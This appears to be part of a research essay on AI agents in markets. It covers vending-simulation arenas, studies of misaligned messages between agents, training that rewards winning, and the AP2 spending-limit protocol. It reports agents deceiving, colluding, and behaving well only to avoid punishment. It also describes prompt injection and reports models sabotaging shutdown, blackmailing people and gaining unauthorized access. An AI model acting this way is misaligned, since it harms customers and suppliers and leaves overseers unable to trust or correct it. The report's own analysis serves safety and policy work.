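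Lying can therefore be profitable in a single negotiation, but Astra, the model that earned the most, reportedly never lied. This counts against the idea that an agent has to deceive to do well in this simulation. But Astra may simply be better at running a business, and it might have earned more by lying.

Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times, while Claude Opus 5 formed cartels. Opus 5.5 also earned less, $9,235 compared with $11,182, but rejecting collusion can't explain that difference because those earnings come from runs without rivals, where there was nobody to collude with.

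All three models in the September arena lied to suppliers, so those games had no honest competitor. An earlier contest came closer to a test of survival. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Opus 4.7 does better when each model runs alone, averaging about $10,900 on Andon Labs' leaderboard against about $7,500 for GPT-5.5. The claim of clean tactics came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5. Andon Labs partly supported it in its September post, reporting that the prices GPT-5.5 quoted were accurate. Still, the contest compared only one pair of models, and they differed in many ways besides honesty.

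Another post, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. It seemed to behave well to avoid punishment. It called colluding with a rival "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. An agent that behaves well only because it expects a penalty might stop if it concluded that nobody was watching.

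TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports on a test in which AI agents had to make more money than their rivals and could report problems to management. Every report got the same automatic reply, and management never acted. Opus 5 recognized at one point that price-fixing could break US antitrust law, but it proposed or joined price-fixing schemes and broke 11 truces. The GPT model broke two truces, and Kimi broke one.

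### What the agents wrote to one another

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) measured this conduct across 20 earlier arena runs with 13 models. One of the four researchers works at Andon Labs. The researchers classified an email between agents as misaligned if it made a false factual claim, manipulated the recipient, proposed or signalled collusion over retail prices, or made a threat. By this definition, 12.6 percent of 2,583 emails were misaligned, and every run had some.

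In some emails, agents plainly tried to form a cartel. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to Gemini 3 Pro that they both charge $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water. About 21 percent of the misaligned emails involved collusion, and about 65 percent contained false factual claims.

Many of these false claims may have been careless. The researchers had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of them, and their main classifier found no explicit intention to deceive in any. The summaries omit part of the reasoning, so the classifier may have missed some intent. The agents could have checked all 137 of their false claims about payments against their bank records, and in 73 percent of those cases the agent had looked at the records within the previous simulated day.

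Telling the agent not to lie might do little to reduce such errors. Requiring it to check its records before making a claim might work better, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

Misconduct also varied with what rivals did. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a rival had 65 percent higher odds of sending one back, so a 10 percent chance would become about 15.5 percent. This is a correlation, but it remained when the researchers compared each agent with its own usual behaviour.

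Twelve of the models had also run a machine alone, and they made an average of $3,076 alone and $1,447 when competing in the arena. Li and colleagues don't attribute the difference to misaligned emails, since rivals selling to the same customers would reduce profits anyway. Models that earned more alone were no more or less likely to send misaligned emails. The arenas mixed models with rates of misconduct from 3.5 to 38.1 percent of emails, but Li and colleagues didn't examine whether the worse-behaved models earned more than their rivals.

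### A shop with real customers

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They prompted the agent to generate profits and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the shop made no profit in its first phase because the agent's mistakes added up and customers could exploit its discounts. An autobidder can't be exploited this way because nobody can talk it into a lower price. The shop did better in a second phase, but a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all arrived together, so the improvement doesn't show whether tighter instructions alone would have been enough.

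### Training a model to win

Training that rewards success can also change models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to win over simulated audiences in three settings.

| Setting | Competitive gain | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% gain in vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
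| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

An increase of 188.6 percent is almost a tripling, so if 10 posts in 1,000 had contained disinformation before, about 29 would afterwards. The percentages don't show how common the behaviour was to begin with, or how much of the gain came from deception rather than better writing.

The models misbehaved even when instructed to stay truthful. This is a harder test than the honest wording in *Toolflation*, because nobody retrained the sellers there to win. Training can favour whatever gets results, so models may learn to ignore an instruction if doing so works better. The previous section described a similar effect, in which bankruptcy and copying made agents cheap and inaccurate.

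### Limits that nobody set

Most of these agents were given no limits on their conduct. Li and colleagues searched 52 archived requests to the arena models and found no instruction about deception or collusion. The main *Toolflation* experiments also did not tell sellers whether to be honest. The Gemini sellers mostly complied when told to be accurate, but they still averaged 0.8 unsupported claims per description.

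Some evidence shows limits failing. Besides El and Zou's results, Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Mingdai Yang and others in which merchant agents had to beat a rival. The agents claimed features their products lacked, even when told to be honest. An instruction can restrain a competing agent in one setting and fail in another, but these experiments differ in too many ways to show why.

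One objection to this evidence is that it comes largely from simulations. The *Toolflation* tools were real, but nobody published their new descriptions, and the vending agents dealt with invented customers and suppliers. Andon Labs notes that a model can excuse bad conduct if it thinks no real person will suffer, which would make simulated agents look worse than deployed ones. But an agent that expects its testers to punish it could look better than it would in a real shop.

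The prompts may also exaggerate the problem, since a real employer would seldom tell a shop manager that only the bank balance matters. But vendors write the instructions for their own sellers, and some have a reason to leave out honesty. The vendor of the contact database would have lost all its selections if it had insisted on accuracy. Like an advertiser's budget, a requirement to be honest lasts only if the principal wants to keep it or someone else can impose it.

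Competition doesn't force every agent to deceive. GPT-5.6 Sol's claims stayed close to its evidence under the same pressure that made Gemini's claims worse. But vendors might still choose the model that wins more sales, which for weak tools was Gemini. Weak tools won between 867 and 1,926 of 7,200 selections in each market with Gemini sellers, and at most 18 in any other market.

None of the experiments tested a bounded objective of the kind autobidders have. A budget would have made no difference to the *Toolflation* sellers, because writing a false description costs nothing. A cost limit could even encourage lying. If Opus 5.5 had been allowed to pay no more than $1.00 per soda, it would have had more reason to invent the competing quote. An agent told to stop at a profit of $5,000 would have no reason to lie after reaching it, but it would have the usual incentive to lie until then.

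Agents like these need limits on what they may say and do, and someone has to be able to check that they stay within those limits. A store that hosts tools can see what each tool returns, so Tang and colleagues suggest that it publish records of those results beside the tools' descriptions. A supplier, however, has no record of what a customer paid elsewhere.

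## Spending limits on AI agents that buy for people

A limit on payments is easier to enforce than a limit on conduct, because a payment has to go through a wallet, bank or card network that can refuse it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, gives shopping agents something close to an autobidder's budget. The user signs a spending limit, and the companies that handle the purchase check the purchase against it before the payment goes through.

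In April 2026 Google gave the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for its work on passkeys. Mastercard contributed a related scheme, Verifiable Intent, which it had developed with Google, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes Verifiable Intent as a tamper-proof log of what a user told an agent to do and when. A log can help settle a dispute later, but someone has to check a payment in time to stop it. AP2 specifies who makes that check and how.

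### From a request to a signed authorization

Suppose a user wants a particular pair of trainers and will pay up to $200, but doesn't want to keep checking whether they are in stock. The agent drafts a two-part authorization, which AP2 calls a mandate. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable shoes and shops. The payment mandate sets the maximum price and can also restrict the payee, the card and the payment dates. A screen that the language model doesn't control shows the draft to the user, who might approve it with a fingerprint.

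Approval creates a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The key may belong to the user or to the company that provides the agent. If the company signs, anyone who checks the authorization has to trust that the company obtained the user's consent. AP2 therefore requires the company to keep the key where the agent cannot access it.

Once the agent finds the shoes, the shop signs a cart that fixes the item and the price. The agent then signs a final version of each mandate with its own key, which the user's authorization identifies. Each final version includes a hash of the cart, a short code that would change if anyone altered the item or the price. This prevents a thief from attaching the approval to a different order.

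AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase in which the user authorizes an agent to spend up to $200 on one pair of women's size 9 shoes from one shop. The authorization lasts an hour, and the agent signs a $199 payment after thirteen seconds.

A shopping agent drafts the spending limit it has to obey, whereas an autobidder can't request a larger budget. The shopping agent could propose a limit of $300 instead of $200, and a user in a hurry might approve it.

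### A $240 offer

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the checks among several companies.

| Question | Who checks |
|---|---|
| Are these the shoes the user asked for? | The shop |
| Is the shop on the user's list? | The shop, the wallet and any card network involved |
| Is the price within the limit? | The wallet and any card network involved |
| Has the authorization expired? | Each company that receives it |
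| Does the payment belong to this cart? | The shop's payment processor |

The checks have to run in ordinary software that always gives the same answer for the same input, not in a language model. The wallet runs its checks before it releases the payment token, a code that the shop needs to collect the money.

Suppose the only pair left costs $240. The agent can put the shoes in a cart and sign for them, but the wallet compares $240 with the $200 maximum and doesn't release the token. Like a broker's pre-trade checks, this stops the purchase before any money moves. If an authorization doesn't cover the requested purchase, AP2 treats the mismatch as a final error, so the agent can't retry the same purchase with that authorization.

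The agent can look for a cheaper shop, wait for the price to fall or ask the user to approve $240. The cap limits the agent but not the user, who can raise it at any time, as an advertiser can raise a budget.

### Bargaining under a cap

A cap that the agent can't exceed may get the user a better price than no cap would. Suppose the shop paid $150 for the shoes. If it believes that the agent can't pay more than $200, it does better to accept $200 than to lose the sale. Hadfield and Koh relate this to the economist Thomas Schelling's insight that a principal can often gain by sending an agent who is less desperate to reach a deal. It is much easier to choose an AI agent's preferences than a human agent's.

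The advantage shrinks if the shop expects the user to approve $240 when asked. The shop can also set its own limit. If its agent can't accept less than $220, there is no sale, even if the user values the shoes at $240. A price between $150 and $240 would have left both better off. Hadfield and Koh warn that the freedom to choose agents' preferences could lead to a race to the bottom that destroys such gains.

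A spending cap helps in bargaining only if the shop knows about it, but a shop that knows the cap can also charge the full amount, as a seller could with the ad-buying agent's price ceiling. AP2 sends the payment mandate to the wallet, the network and the payment processor, so the shop doesn't normally see the maximum price. A shop that processes its own payments would see it after that cart's price was fixed, but could use it to price the customer's next order.

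### Purchases that stay under the cap

Suppose the user wants shoes and a jacket that together cost $240, and the agent places two orders of $120. If the checkout mandate lists both items, the shop must reject an order that contains only one. If the mandate lists no items, the $200 limit on a single payment doesn't block either order.

AP2 then relies on a rule against using the same authorization twice. The agent's software must not sign a second order unless it has received a signed rejection of the first. A faulty or hijacked agent might break this rule. AP2 allows wallets, networks and payment processors to refuse the second order but doesn't require them to.

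For repeat purchases, the user can also set a total budget. If that budget is $200 and the user's agent has already spent $120, whoever checks a second $120 order must add the two and refuse it. This works if the same company sees both orders. If the authorization covered cards in two wallets, each wallet might count only its own $120. AP2 requires a running total but doesn't explain how separate wallets would share one. Ad-buying agents have the same problem when they order from several sellers.

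Software can misread even a single spending limit. AP2 defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, so the $200 limit in the sample purchase appears as 20000, but the documentation's example of this field shows 100.50. Software that read 20000 as dollars would approve a $20,000 purchase.

The check also compares the cap with the payment, not with the total the user will owe. Suppose the shop offers the $240 shoes for $20 now and $20 a month for 11 months. The first payment is far below the $200 cap. The wallet could refuse the later payments if the user had not authorized them, but the user might still owe the money under the contract.

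Other bad terms cost nothing at the time of purchase. AP2's sample cart allows returns within 30 days, but none of AP2's standard limits covers returns, so an agent could accept a cart that allows none. Developers can define new limits, such as "must be returnable". But under AP2's rules, a shop treats any limit it doesn't recognize as failed, so a user who added one could buy only from shops that had adopted it, unless the user approved the cart in person.

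An agent could also pay $199 for shoes worth $80. According to the documentation, an agent under an attacker's influence may choose badly, and the limits only bound the worst outcome, which for a single purchase is a loss of $200.

These limits apply only to purchases made through AP2. An agent with a saved card number could open an account at a shop that doesn't use AP2 and pay $240 there. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through AI agents, uses AP2 authorizations only if both the shop and the platform support them.

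Shops may have to deal with several schemes for some time. PYMNTS expects that no single protocol will win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes an attempt to make the three companies' schemes work together. AP2 is still in pre-release. Its sample code uses mock payment companies, and according to its documentation, users will delegate purchases fully "in the near future". AP2 shows how an outside party could enforce a limit on a shopping agent, but not yet how reliably this works in practice.

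### Who pays for a bad purchase

AP2 provides signed records of what the user authorized, what the shop offered and what each company accepted. A card network can use these records to settle a dispute, but AP2 doesn't decide who bears a loss. If a $240 payment went through despite the $200 limit, the records would show that the wallet or network should have stopped it. If the agent spent $199 on poor shoes, they would show that the user had authorized such a purchase, which might make a refund harder to get.

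Similarly, under the law of agency, a principal is normally liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority, as Hadfield and Koh explain. A $240 purchase exceeds the agent's actual authority, but a shop that never saw the cap might argue that the agent appeared to have permission. Hadfield and Koh think AI agents will probably need new rules, partly because users may have no reliable way to control what an agent does.

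Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) write in *The Coasean Singularity* that the choice of liability rules is contested. The law could hold people liable for using an agent carelessly, or hold the firms that develop or deploy it liable regardless of fault. They consider the European Union's 2024 product liability directive the most advanced attempt so far. The directive extends liability for defective products to software, including later updates.

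Another option is to give agents legal personhood, so a customer could sue the agent itself. Hadfield and Koh point out that the agent would then need assets in its own name for a court to seize. Unlike an autobidder, such an agent might be able to reinvest its earnings.

### Whether agents keep to limits by themselves

AP2's designers placed the checks outside the language model because they assume nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text an agent reads gives it new instructions. For example, a product page might contain a hidden instruction to buy the most expensive version. AP2's rules therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker, even one that normally behaves well.

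AI models' poor results on tests of economic reasoning are also a reason for caution. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Raman and others in which GPT-4 Turbo, the top model of 2024, scored only 33 percent better than guessing on tests that included games and choices under risk. In tests from 2025, almost all the models did barely better than guessing on problems about maximizing profit.

Those models are now old, and the tests measured reasoning, not obedience. An agent's result on a test about profit doesn't show whether it would keep to a $200 spending cap. The experiments on honesty in the previous section come closer to testing obedience, and their results were mixed.

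An outside check on spending makes the agent's obedience less important, but its skill still matters. Hadfield and Koh mention bargaining experiments by Zhu and others in which some AI agents got much better deals than others. Under the same $200 cap, a good negotiator might buy a pair of shoes for $150, while a poor one might pay $199 for the same pair.

### Resources that a spending cap doesn't count

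A spending cap limits an agent only when the agent has to pay. It doesn't restrict which accounts the agent can log in to, how much computing power it uses, what it reveals about its user or how many people it contacts.

Some of these activities cost other people money. Shahidi and colleagues note that visitors don't pay a website for each page they request, so the site's owner would pay for a surge in agent traffic. An agent could request 10,000 pages to save its user $5 on shoes without spending any of the $200. In 2025, Cloudflare, a web traffic company, introduced a feature that lets sites charge AI agents for such visits. If the user paid these charges, some of the cost would count toward a spending cap.

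An agent can also send messages, write posts and apply for jobs at almost no cost. Shahidi and colleagues cite many employers who report receiving several times as many job applications as in earlier years. Each applicant may benefit from applying more widely, but employers then find it harder to pick the right person. If a platform bans someone whose agent sends spam, that person can open more accounts.

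AP2 protects some personal data by showing each company only the parts of an authorization it needs, but it doesn't govern what the agent tells a shop in conversation. Shahidi and colleagues warn that firms could infer a pregnancy from late-night browsing or vitamin purchases and offer the person a lower salary because of it. A $15 vitamin purchase, well within an agent's spending limit, could expose a user to this harm.

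Access to computer systems raises the most serious concern. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, which evaluates AI systems, published reports on OpenAI agents that had gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A spending limit does not restrict such behaviour.

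The FIDO Alliance is also working on access. It wants services to be able to verify that an agent is acting for an authenticated user and "within defined parameters", according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*. AP2's documentation suggests that its system of signed permissions could eventually cover more than payments. An email service could then let an agent read order confirmations but not send messages. This would restrain an agent that asks for access, but not one that gets around the check.

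### Who will supply the agents

Shahidi and colleagues divide future agents by who provides them. A bring-your-own agent works for its user across many shops, while a bowling-shoe agent comes from the platform, like the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. Google's autobidder is a bowling-shoe agent by this definition.

A platform's own agent is easy to set up and can use data that outside agents can't access. But it may steer users towards what the platform wants to sell, and it makes leaving the platform harder. An agent that users bring themselves can compare shops and is more likely to follow their preferences, but it may cost more, and platforms could slow or block it.

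How providers charge will also affect whose interests agents serve. Human agents often take a percentage of the sale. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to have less power to charge high prices, because copying software costs almost nothing, and think advertising might pay for some of them entirely. Suppose two shops sell the same shoes for $150 and $199, and the more expensive shop pays the agent's provider $10 per sale. The agent could choose the $199 pair, costing the user an extra $49, and still pass every check under a $200 spending cap.

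Competition between providers might limit such steering if users could detect it. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to help buyers, especially in markets where firms profit from customers' mistakes. For example, an agent could work out which phone contract suits its user's calling habits, and advertising might influence it less than it would a person.

AP2 allows one company to play several or all of the roles. The provider of a shopping agent could also run the approval screen and the wallet. It would then draft the limit, show it to the user and check purchases against it, so the user would depend on that company almost as much as an advertiser depends on Google.
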